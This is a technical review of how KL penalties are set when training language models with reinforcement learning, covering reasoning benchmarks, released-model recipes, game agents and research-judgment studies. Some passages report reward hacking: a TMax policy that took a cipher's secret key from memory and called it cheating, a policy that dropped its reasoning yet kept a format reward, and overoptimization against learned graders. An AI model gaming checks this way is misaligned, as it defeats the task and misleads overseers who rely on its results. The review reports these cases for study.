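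Huang and colleagues selected checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for the Qwen2.5 model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Scores on science and general-knowledge tests also rose. With a different training algorithm, the AIME 2025 gain shrank to 0.2 points and general scores fell slightly.

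Updating the reference model helped while the policy was improving quickly, but it was better to freeze it later. On the Qwen2.5 model, resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than keeping it fixed throughout. On the Qwen3 model, resetting it at every step gave fast early gains followed by a decline, and freezing it after 110 or 180 steps prevented the decline.

### Tokens that decide the answer

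The average KL divergence can be small even when the policy changes a lot at a few important tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) define critical tokens as the few that largely determine whether the final answer is right. They found that even a small KL penalty limits exploration at these tokens, and they propose removing it there while keeping it elsewhere.

The tilted-policy formula shows when a small β can matter. Suppose a correct solution requires a step that the reference takes once in 10,000 attempts. The log-odds against that step are 9.2, so the optimal policy reaches even odds only if 1/β is at least 9.2, which means β is at most 0.11. The limit falls to 0.054 if the solution needs two such steps and to 0.022 if it needs five. These steps would hardly change the average KL per token. Raising the probability of one step from 0.01% to 90% adds 8 nats, or 0.008 nats per token in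 a 1,000-token solution.

This optimum is hard to find because the policy has to sample the rare steps before the reward can reinforce them, and after each success the penalty pulls their probabilities back toward the reference. Removing the penalty at critical tokens helps, but the trainer has to identify those tokens without also removing it where the reference is right.

The penalty could also make the written reasoning a less faithful account of how the policy reaches its answers, if it keeps the wording of the reasoning close to the reference model's while the reward changes the answers. Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this.

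### Why the studies disagree

The age of the samples explains the results better than any other single factor. If a trainer generates responses, splits them into several parts and updates the policy on each part in turn, the later updates use responses from an older version of the policy.

| Experiment | Oldest responses, in policy updates | β | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 0 | not reported | slower training, lower scores |
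| Shah and colleagues, program prediction | 0 | 0.1 | lower scores |
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 3 | 0.0001 | slower loss of entropy |
| Huang and colleagues, 7 billion | 15 | 0.001 to 0.1 | later decline |
| Shah and colleagues, number puzzle | 5 to 20 | 0.005 | stable training |

The penalty only slowed learning when the samples were fresh, but it helped, at least for a while, when they were older. Hu and colleagues achieved stability partly by generating 8,192 responses for each policy update, against 512 for Huang and colleagues, which also makes each update less noisy. A trainer who can't generate that many may get some of the same stability from a small penalty. If old samples are the problem, though, limiting each round of updates addresses it more directly than a penalty tied to the starting model. This pattern comes from only a few experiments, which also differ in other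 ways.

Run length matters mainly relative to the amount of training data. The main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used about 141,000 prompts drawn from 129,000 problems, so the policy saw most problems about once. Huang and colleagues' policy had made roughly four passes over its 17,000 problems, or about 72,000 prompts, when its accuracy peaked. Repeated passes give a policy more chances to learn patterns that work only on those problems. Hu and colleagues found that results soon stopped improving when they trained on small academic datasets, so adding problems may do more than raising β to prevent the decline in accuracy.

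The penalty's effect doesn't vary consistently with model size. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues with an exact checker, the penalty hurt a 0.5-billion-parameter model and barely affected a larger one. But NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model seemed to benefit from a penalty, and most of the 7-billion-parameter models did not.

All these experiments used programmatic checks for the reward, so differences in reward accuracy can't explain why their results disagree. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the checker with a weak judge, their larger model collapsed without a KL penalty, so the results in favour of β = 0 don't carry over to a reward that is often wrong.

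The choice of estimator makes the KL penalty look worse than it should in some tests. Many tests, including Skywork's, put the KL term in the loss, and Shah and colleagues found that the usual estimator there, K3, did worse than K1 in the reward at the same β. But the estimator can't explain all the negative results. Hu and colleagues also tried a penalty in the reward and still did best without a penalty, and no version beat the unpenalized run in Shah and colleagues' program-prediction test.

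## What developers of released models report

Controlled experiments change one setting at a time, but a developer preparing a model for release has to choose all the settings together. Published recipes therefore show which penalty the developers chose, but not how much it contributed. In the table, a β of 0 means no penalty. The rows for GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, come from a lecture by Lambert. The tasks listed for K3 come from *Kimi K3* (2026).

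| Model | Year | Reward or tasks | β | Reference | Reason, or what replaced the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Reward model trained on human rankings | 0.02 | Fixed: the model after supervised fine-tuning | Labelers preferred values of 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 2025 | Correct answers, with a length penalty | Set through a step size | The latest policy, updated every round | Works on older samples without correction |
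| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | Exact check | 0 | None | Most stable training and best scores |
| DAPO | 2025 | Exact check | 0 | None | More room to explore |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 2025 | Programmatic checks | 0.0001 | Reset between runs | Slower loss of entropy |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | Includes tool use | 0 | None | Faster improvement |
| TMax | 2026 | Tests of the finished task | 0 | None | The penalty lowered reward |
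| Kimi K3 | 2026 | General, tool-using and coding tasks | 0 | None fixed | A limit on drift from the sampling policy |

InstructGPT, which was trained on a learned reward, has by far the largest KL coefficient of the eight models. Where programs check the results, developers have used a tiny penalty or none. The formula β* = c/reliability predicts this direction, but Anthropic's research assistants, from the same year as InstructGPT, were also trained on a learned reward, with a β of 0.001. Developers also copy each other's recipes, so the eight models are not eight independent tests.

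A training recipe is weak evidence about any one of its parts. The developers of Kimi k1.5 also penalized long responses, removed problems with easily guessed answers and started training on easier tasks. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* notes that combining so many tricks makes it less clear what each one did. It also advises readers to suspect tuning or some other hidden difference when a new method doesn't beat its baseline by roughly a factor of two.

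Developers rarely report settings that failed, though the developers of the code-writing model Kevin did report that β = 0.001 had held back their training run. A zero in the table can therefore mean either that the developers tried a penalty and rejected it or that they never tried one. The table also overrepresents models with public weights. OpenAI published InstructGPT's settings in 2022, but closed laboratories now rarely publish β, so outsiders can't tell whether the strongest models are trained with a KL penalty.

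Defaults in training software are further evidence of common practice. According to Lambert, open-instruct, the library behind the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 models, has a fixed β of 0.05 and puts the KL term in the loss. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to the company's training service, gives a default of 0 but calls 0.05 a good starting point and warns that 0.1 or more may make reward rise more slowly.

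The two values of 0.05 are not equivalent. Thinking Machines applies the penalty to each token's advantage, the amount by which a response's reward beats the average of its group:

```
adjusted advantage = advantage + β · (average KL − this token's KL)
```

If half the responses in a group are correct, a correct one has an advantage of 0.5. If a token in that response has a KL estimate 2 nats above the average, its advantage falls by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, or a fifth. Subtracting the average KL reduces noise without weakening the penalty. This form corresponds to K1 in the reward, which Shah and colleagues found to behave quite differently from a KL term in the loss at the same β.

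### The penalty in the Kimi models

Accounts of the Kimi models seem to contradict each other, mostly because they differ on what counts as a reference. Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) says that Kimi models use a loss that already contains a KL term.

Interconnects describes the algorithm for k1.5 as a variant of online policy mirror descent, which means that each round solves a penalized problem centred on the latest policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) writes the Kimi loss as

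```
loss = average of ( (1/η) · log[ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − r(x, y) + b(x) )²
```

Here π_t is the policy at the start of the round, which also generates the responses. The term b(x) is a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, and η is a step size.

Differentiating the square shows where the penalty is. Up to a constant factor, the push on a response is

```
( r − b − (1/η) · log[ π / π_t ] ) · gradient of log π
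```

This is an ordinary reward update with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, where β equals 1/η. Suppose η is 2, so β is 0.5. If a correct response beats the baseline by 0.5, the loss raises its probability until the log-ratio reaches 1, about 2.7 times the starting probability, and lowers it beyond that point. On the first update of a round, the log-ratio is zero, so the penalty has no effect.

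When the next round begins, the new policy becomes the reference π_t and the log-ratio returns to zero. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it can end up from the original model. By the earlier arithmetic for resets, if each round reached its optimum, 100 rounds at β = 0.5 would end where a single run at β = 0.005 against the original model would.

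k1.5 has a KL penalty for stability, but only toward its own latest version, so Lambert's statement is right about a fixed reference model. Lambert says K3 limits drift by ignoring the gradient from tokens whose log-ratio between the training and sampling policies falls outside an interval. It is unclear from either account whether K3 also keeps the squared term. None of these accounts describes a Kimi model tied to its starting point, so the Kimi models provide no evidence for an anchor.

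### The trade-off in TMax

The most informative recent recipe is for TMax, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that complete tasks by running commands in a terminal. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports what the developers gained and lost when they tried a KL penalty. They started from Qwen models that had already been through extensive post-training. The policy could make up to 64 tool calls per task, and a program then tested the result.

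Ivison and colleagues report that training was unstable and that reward often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered overall reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. They show reward curves for their other stability measures but describe this comparison in only one sentence, so the size of the trade-off is hard to judge. Using a different coefficient or resetting the reference model might have changed the trade-off.

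The way Ivison and colleagues chose the final model probably made the penalty look less useful. They ran most models for 500 steps, tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best. A collapse after the best checkpoint therefore didn't affect the result, but lower reward before it did. Developers who can't test checkpoints that often would gain more from a milder collapse. Ivison and colleagues expect longer, stable runs to give much better models.

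They relied on three other measures for stability:

- They computed the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities, in 32-bit precision, because the programs that generated the responses and trained the model were giving different probabilities for the same tokens.
- They sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8.
- They replaced GRPO with divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. Reward still fell in some runs, but less.

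Without a penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. It also improved on tests outside its training, from 44.0% to 53.5% on fixing real software bugs and from 73.3% to 91.1% on the AIME mathematics competition. Removing the penalty did no visible harm, at least on these related skills. *Recent reasoning research* suggested that a penalty could still help when training starts from an instruction-tuned model, but TMax supports that only for stability.

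TMax also shows that a programmatic check can be far from exact. In an audit, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 76% of the original 14,601 training tasks had tests that were too weak and that another 11% leaked the answer. These labels come from only one model, but Ivison and colleagues acted on them, repairing more than 12,000 tasks and discarding about 1,000.

A light check of the 9-billion-parameter model found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the policy was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the program's memory, called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the answer anyway. The benchmark gave it no credit. Nobody ran the same check on a penalized policy, so this doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the cheating. By the formula for β*, such weak tests would justify a larger β, but fixing the tests raises reliability without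 slowing learning.

### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax all use a trust region around the sampling policy instead of an anchor to a reference model. Lambert, who co-wrote *Tmax*, sees the same change across 2026 recipes for tool-using models.

Long tool-using runs made drift from the sampling policy a bigger problem. A task can take more than 20 turns, so generating a batch is slow, and trainers update the model while other copies are still generating responses. In TMax, the responses could be up to four updates old. The generating and training programs also round numbers differently, so their probabilities can differ even when the weights are identical.

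Small differences between the token probabilities of the training and sampling copies multiply over a long response, as GRPO's token weights do. TMax allowed responses of up to 65,536 tokens. At that length, if the training copy gave each token a log-probability 0.0001 lower than the sampling copy did, the whole response would be about 700 times less likely under the training copy.

In pilot runs for TMax, instability increased with more than 10 turns and did not appear with fewer than five. More turns usually mean longer text and slower generation, so the turn count alone may not be the cause.

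A penalty toward the starting model addresses this problem only indirectly, because the policy can be close to its starting model and still differ from the copy that generated the batch. That may be why the penalty in TMax made the collapse less severe but did not prevent it. The penalty also slows every change, including useful ones, while a trust region acts only on tokens where the samples have become misleading.

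PPO's clipping already serves as a trust region, but Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that it suits language models badly. The probability ratio of a sampled token is a noisy measure of how much the whole distribution has changed, so clipping that ratio is too strict for rare tokens and too lenient for common ones.

Their method, DPPO, estimates the divergence directly. The version in TMax uses total variation and treats the vocabulary as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The divergence is then just the difference between the token's two probabilities, and TMax ignores tokens where it exceeds 0.1. Two tokens show how this differs from clipping with the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2:

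| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Within clipping range? | Difference | Within DPPO limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 3 | no | 0.0002 | yes |
| Common | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | yes | 0.15 | no |

The rare token's probability has tripled, but the distribution has hardly changed, and a rounding error could produce the same ratio. The common token has lost 0.15 of probability to other tokens, which could change the rest of the response, yet clipping would not stop the change from continuing. K3's interval still applies to the log-ratio, so it may share some of this weakness if the interval is narrow.

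Developers who use these limits mostly monitor the distance from the starting model without controlling it. Lambert says that practitioners track the KL curve during training and treat a very large value as a likely sign of a bug or a broken model. In his example, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model was trained with β = 0 and a verifiable reward. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. This was a single run with a reward that left little to exploit. If a reward model had large errors, the true reward could fall steadily while the KL curve looked similar.

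## Studies that start from human experts and refine on outcomes

Most developers of released models start reinforcement learning from a general-purpose model. A trainer who wants good judgment could instead first train a model to copy experts' decisions, then refine it on actual outcomes. Games offer the clearest test of this approach because the final score is exact and large records of human play exist.

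### Games anchored to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built AI players for chess, Go and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. They started from models that predict human moves. Their Diplomacy algorithm, piKL, looks for moves with a high expected score minus a penalty for departing from the human model. For a single decision, the solution is the tilted policy, with the human model as the reference and a weight λ in place of β. In chess and Go, an ordinary tree search guided by the human model has nearly the same effect.

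Suppose the human model plays the usual move 90% of the time and a rare move 10% of the time, and the rare move has an expected score 0.2 higher. At λ = 1, the trained policy picks the rare move 12% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it picks it 45% of the time, and at λ = 0.01 almost always.

Jacob and colleagues judged their players by how well they played and by how often they predicted the move a person had made. In chess and Go, search with a suitable weight on the imitation model beat the imitation model alone on both measures. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and played much better. A little optimization on outcomes probably removed mistakes that the imitation model makes but people don't.

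In Diplomacy, an agent needs a low λ to choose strong moves, but it also needs to predict the other players, who are often weaker. If it assumes that they play at the same low λ, it will expect moves that people don't make. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) therefore draws each player's λ from a distribution. With its algorithm, DiL-piKL, the agent plays at the low end of the range but models its opponents as having a λ anywhere in it. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two agents trained this way had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

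Meta's Cicero (2022) used piKL to plan its moves while it negotiated with people in ordinary language, and it scored more than double the human average over 40 online games. Later work applied a similar penalty to simulated drivers that share the road with people. In all these cases the reward measures the outcome exactly, but the outcome depends on how people behave, so keeping the policy close to human behaviour is still useful.

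### Anchors that fade

If the only goal is to beat the starting model, the penalty can weaken as training proceeds. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) trained a new agent, the student, with an extra loss that pulled it toward the action choices of previously trained teacher agents. The weight on this loss had to fall for the student to overtake its teachers. Schmitt and colleagues adjusted the weight with population-based training, which runs many copies with different settings and repeatedly replaces the worst with altered versions of the best. With several specialist teachers, the student needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final score was 42% higher.

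Video PreTraining first trained a Minecraft agent to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video of human play, then rewarded it for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. High KL coefficients had proved too restrictive and low ones ineffective, so the coefficient started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each iteration. The effect of this slow decay depends on the length of the run.

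Without the KL penalty, the agent learned to collect logs and make planks but got little further, probably because it forgot the later skills before it got far enough to earn any reward for them. With the decaying penalty, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. The penalty therefore mattered most for skills that are rewarded late, and it could safely decay because the reward for each item was exact.

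### Four studies of research judgment

Four studies train language models to judge or propose research, each with a different substitute for a game's final score. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses benchmark results. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses scores for research plans, given by a stronger language model standing in for a human expert. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted results of experiments and checks some of the predictions by running the experiments.

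| Study | Training data | Reward | β | Failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, judge | 720,341 pairs of papers | 1 for picking the more cited paper | 0.03 | None |
| Tong and colleagues, idea generator | 4,000 papers as starting points | Share of comparisons won before the judge | 0.001 | None |
| Mule and colleagues | 10,619 pairs of ideas | 3 or −3 for the prediction, plus or minus up to 1 for format | 0.00001 | Reasoning disappeared or became repetitive |
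| Ye and Benton | About 300 research proposals, and 500 story prompts | An expert's score, or a cheaper model's imitation of it | 0 for stories, no value given for research plans | Mode collapse and overoptimization |
| Lin and colleagues | 40 model-training tasks | Predicted gain from an experiment | No KL term in the stated objective | Reward rankings fell below chance without new experiments |

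None of the four studies includes a sweep of β among its main results. Mule and colleagues tried a second value, but only to fix a failing run, and they changed another setting at the same time. The studies relied instead on fine-tuning first, stopping early, or correcting the reward during training.

These studies also lack the kind of reference model that made the method work in games, which was a model of how people play. Their reference was usually a general-purpose model, which may have no particular skill at judging research, so a KL penalty toward it mainly preserves language and general knowledge.

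### Predicting which paper or idea wins

Tong and colleagues collected 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on arXiv, an online preprint archive, and paired papers from the same subfield and period. They kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. Physics papers made up 83% of the pairs. The model takes both titles, abstracts and publication dates as input, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations.

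A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both presentation orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Training with GRPO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% without such training. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, the model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The citation counts for these papers date from July 2026, so the test measures early attention rather than long-term influence. The main test pairs are also easier than many training pairs, because the two papers' citation counts had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count.

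The judge also did well at predicting peer-review scores, which it had not trained on. It picked the higher-scored paper in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference, up from 76.8% before training. These pairs were easy to tell apart because they came from the top and bottom tenths of submissions. On 160 pairs of biology preprints from a different archive, the gain was only 5.6 points.

The penalty can hardly have affected the verdicts. If the reference picks the right paper half the time, a policy that always picks it has a KL divergence from the reference of log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.03, that reduces the reward by 0.02, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The penalty matters more for the reasoning before the answer, which the reward ignores and which can drift by far more nats. The penalty may also have helped preserve other skills, since scores on five general benchmarks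 changed by at most 1.5 points for the two main models, but confirming this would require a run at β = 0.

Mule and colleagues asked for a narrower prediction, namely which of two ideas scored higher on a given benchmark. They took results from public leaderboards for language tasks and had a language model describe each idea without its results. They checked the test set descriptions by hand and corrected or removed the ones that were incomplete or wrong, about 12%.

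Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, without any reasoning, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5, without training on the task, scored 61.1%. The best models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 71% to 73%. On 1,750 pairs that another group had collected, the best reasoning model scored 67.5% and the one fine-tuned on answers scored 63.4%. The models trained by reinforcement learning were therefore less accurate on familiar data, but the best of them may have learned something more general.

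### Right answers after broken reasoning

Mule and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using DAPO. Partway through training, the policy stopped writing reasoning. It still earned the format reward, which depended only on the tags meant to enclose the reasoning. The team then penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and raised β from 0.00001 to 0.0001. After that, the policy repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer.

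The KL penalty didn't help because it was too small. Suppose the reference would skip its reasoning only once in 485 million responses. Always skipping it would then add 20 nats of KL. Even if the code sums the KL over the response, the penalty is 0.0002 at the lower β and 0.002 at the higher one. A right answer earns 6 more than a wrong one, so raising accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points would offset the larger penalty. The minimum length was probably the only change that affected the policy, which met it by repeating sentences.

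Fine-tuning the policy on examples of reasoning before starting reinforcement learning worked better. Mule and colleagues tried two sets of examples. The smaller drew on 170 pairs of methods for which a published paper explained why one had beaten the other. The larger had 2,738 examples written by GPT-5, all ending in the right answer. Accuracy after fine-tuning alone was 37.5% with the published explanations and 25.5% with GPT-5's examples. Reinforcement learning with DAPO then raised it to 71.4% and 68.9%, respectively, and both policies kept writing coherent reasoning.

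Fine-tuning first made the reasoning readable but didn't make the predictions more accurate. The policy that skipped this step scored 72.7%, and its difference from the fine-tuned policy was too small to matter on 869 test pairs. On the other group's test, the policy that skipped fine-tuning beat the one fine-tuned on published explanations by four points. The readable reasoning probably came from the starting point more than from the KL penalty, because β was still 0.00001. Once most sampled responses contain coherent reasoning, the reward for right answers reinforces those responses.

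The protection was incomplete, because training with Dr. GRPO after the same fine-tuning shortened the reasoning. The policy often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, even when neither description contained a date. Its accuracy matched that of the policy trained with DAPO, so a trainer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

### A trained judge as the reward

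Tong and colleagues also used their judge as a reward model. For each highly cited paper from 2025 that it was given, a second policy proposed eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. A judge with 4 billion parameters compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons it won.

Three other language models then compared the policy's ideas with those of the untrained policy, and the majority vote decided each comparison. The 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of 200 comparisons. When the reward came from the judge before its citation training, the policy won 73%, so most of the gain over an even split didn't depend on the citation training. On papers published later in 2025, the two policies won 83% and 70.5%.

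These results can't rule out overoptimization. The three evaluators received the same prompt as the reward model, which was to pick the paper that would have more citations. A writing style that made weak ideas sound important could therefore raise both the reward and the evaluation score. The evaluators' majority vote matched real citation counts on 84.4% of pairs of published papers, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy on ideas from a policy trained to win such comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation.

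The KL coefficient was 0.001 for the idea generator and 0.03 for the judge. If drift does equal harm in both runs, the formula β* = c/reliability suggests that the idea generator should have had the larger coefficient, because its reward was less reliable. The judge's reward came from actual citation counts, while the idea generator's came from a model that is wrong on some published papers and had not been trained on generated ones.

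### Stopping by hand when an expert gives the scores

Ye and Benton trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the best first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, served as the expert, writing a report on each plan and scoring it from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short stories for a different expert model.

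Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, using up to roughly 100,000 of them. The scores rose by 18 points for research plans and 39 for stories. Further training caused mode collapse, in which the policy's responses become nearly alike, and they stopped the runs by hand based on how far the collapse had gone. They treated the score at that point as the best achievable, so their other results depend on this judgment.

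The expert's score was the true reward in this experiment, so a gap between proxy and true reward didn't cause the collapse. The average score of separate responses doesn't measure whether they differ. The story runs used no KL penalty, and a penalty with a fixed reference would have kept some variety at the optimum. Stopping early also kept some variety, but someone had to watch the responses.

If the expert were a person, scoring 100,000 plans would be impractical. Ye and Benton therefore tried training on scores from Haiku itself, using the expert's grading instructions. The expert's scores for the policy rose at first and then fell. They had the expert score the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last checkpoint before the decline. This recovered 39% of the possible gain for research plans, but only 8% for stories, where the Qwen model was the grader.

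Better instructions for the grader didn't help with research plans. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written reports and scores, then collecting new reports and scores on the current policy's plans every 250 steps, worked better. This recovered the full gain with a tenth of the expert scores. In the story experiment, a grader trained on scores without the written feedback led to overoptimization within 200 steps of every update.

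The grader's training data also limited how far a policy could safely move. Ye and Benton took the graders from successive stages of a story run and trained a new policy from scratch against each. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting model's stories. Only those also trained on later stories produced the full gain, because they stayed accurate after several hundred steps. A grader's agreement with the expert on the reference model's responses is therefore a poor guide to how weak the penalty can safely be.

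Early stopping can also require many expert scores. Some runs needed 100 new ones after every 50 training steps to detect a decline, and most of the expert scores in those runs went to these checks and to choosing between graders. Ye and Benton found overoptimization hard to reverse, so less frequent checks would have put the whole run at risk.

They also tested whether a trainer could predict the decline. At each step, they used the relation between the grader's scores and the expert's to estimate how much the expert's score should change. This estimate is close to the slope that, in theory, should determine β. It was usually positive even while the expert's score was falling, possibly because the policy suddenly began to write incoherent or very long responses. A rule that raises β as the slope falls could therefore react too late.

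### Replacing experiments with predictions

Lin and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to how small language models are trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The true reward is how much a proposal reduces the small model's error compared with a standard recipe. Measuring it means training the small model, which can take 45 hours on one processor. They estimate that measuring every proposal in a typical run would cost more than $16 million.

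They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict the gain instead, after giving it the results of 100 real experiments. They encouraged variety through scoring rules rather than a KL penalty. The rules limited extreme predictions, added a bonus for proposals unlike the others in the same group, and gave repeated and invalid proposals low scores.

Training took 96 steps. After steps 16, 40 and 64, Lin and colleagues ran real experiments on the proposals with the highest predictions and added the results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. This used another 100 experiments and did not change the predicting model's weights.

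To test the corrections, they also trained a policy with only the original 100 results in the prompt, and extended both runs to 128 steps. Without corrections, GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs of the policy's proposals correctly 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, worse than chance. With corrections, its accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. For one family of small models, GPT-6 Sol overrated a change to the training algorithm that made results worse. In the uncorrected run, the share of the policy's proposals for that family that included the change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the corrected run, the first round of experiments showed the error and the share fell to 8%. A KL penalty could only have slowed the shift toward the bad change, because the reward would still have favoured it.

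Lin and colleagues then tested the trained policy with real experiments on new tasks. On the 60 test cases that used ordinary language models, its proposals reduced error by 17.1 units on average, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6 Sol's own proposals. The untrained Qwen model's proposals increased error by 7.9. But 12 of the 60 cases, all from one model family, account for 79% of the trained policy's total error reduction. On the other 48, its proposals reduced error by 4.4 units on average, compared with 3.1 for GPT-6 Sol's.

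The choice of experiments affected the final result less than you would expect from the sharp drop in ranking accuracy. A policy whose predictor started with 200 results and was not corrected during training reached 14.8 units. Correcting with randomly chosen proposals, instead of those with the highest predictions, gave only 10.8.

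## Setting the anchor for research judgment

The four studies of research judgment provide no tested value of β to copy. A trainer can still get a starting value from the formula β* = c/reliability if they know how closely research outcomes follow the quality of the ideas behind them. Experiments on peer review and studies of citation counts give rough estimates of this relationship.

### Agreement between review panels

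Reviewers' ratings arrive within months, which makes them an obvious reward for a model that judges research. NeurIPS has twice measured how noisy they are by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for the 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate.

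The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one set of committees picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A model rewarded for identifying the best papers by this standard would train mostly on noise.

Scores carry more information than decisions, because many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. In 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.58 before discussion. If the committees' errors are independent, this correlation is the reliability of one committee's average, which gives a β* of 1.7c. If each average covers three reviews, the standard formula for averages gives a reliability of about 0.31 for a single review, which raises β* to 3.2c.

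For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence estimated a higher reliability for single reviews, about 0.5. After removing each reviewer's general leniency, they attributed nearly equal variance to shared opinion (1.28) and personal opinion (1.27). By that estimate, averages of three independent reviews should correlate at 0.75, but the committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. Reviewers of the same copy were probably not independent, so a trainer who relies on the number of reviews will overestimate how much averaging helps.

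Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. They compared the 2014 scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes the lower correlation partly to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers. Among those papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25, possibly because clear writing raises both confidence and citations. A policy trained on reviewers' confidence might learn to write clearly about weak ideas.

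In the normal model, reliability is the square of the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If log citations were the true reward, the 0.22 correlation between them and review scores would mean a reliability of 0.05, and the KL budget for review scores should be only 5% of the budget for a perfect reward. This estimate is probably too low, because citations also depend partly on luck.

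### How long citations take to settle

Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019), in *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations*, measured how soon early citations predict later ones. They took 123,128 publications by Italian scientists from 2004 to 2006 and predicted each one's citations after nine years from its citations so far and its journal's impact factor. For 1,113 chemical engineering papers, using log citations, the results were:

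| Years since publication | Share of variance in nine-year citations explained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 92% |

If the trainer uses the regression's prediction as the reward, these shares apply directly to the KL budget. The prediction is already shrunk toward the average, so β can stay at the value that nine-year counts would justify, and the policy moves less because the predictions vary less. After one year, the best KL budget is 46% of what the nine-year counts would support.

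The shares are somewhat inflated because the nine-year total includes the early citations. After three years, the average share was about 80% across 170 subject categories but about 70% in mathematics, where *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) recommends waiting longer than three years.

Nine years may also be too short a test. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) cites a study in which short-term citation counts correlated weakly with totals after 31 years, especially for highly cited papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) concludes from other studies that short windows are justified. Short windows may be adequate for ranking ordinary papers but miss the exceptional ones, which matter most to someone choosing what to fund.

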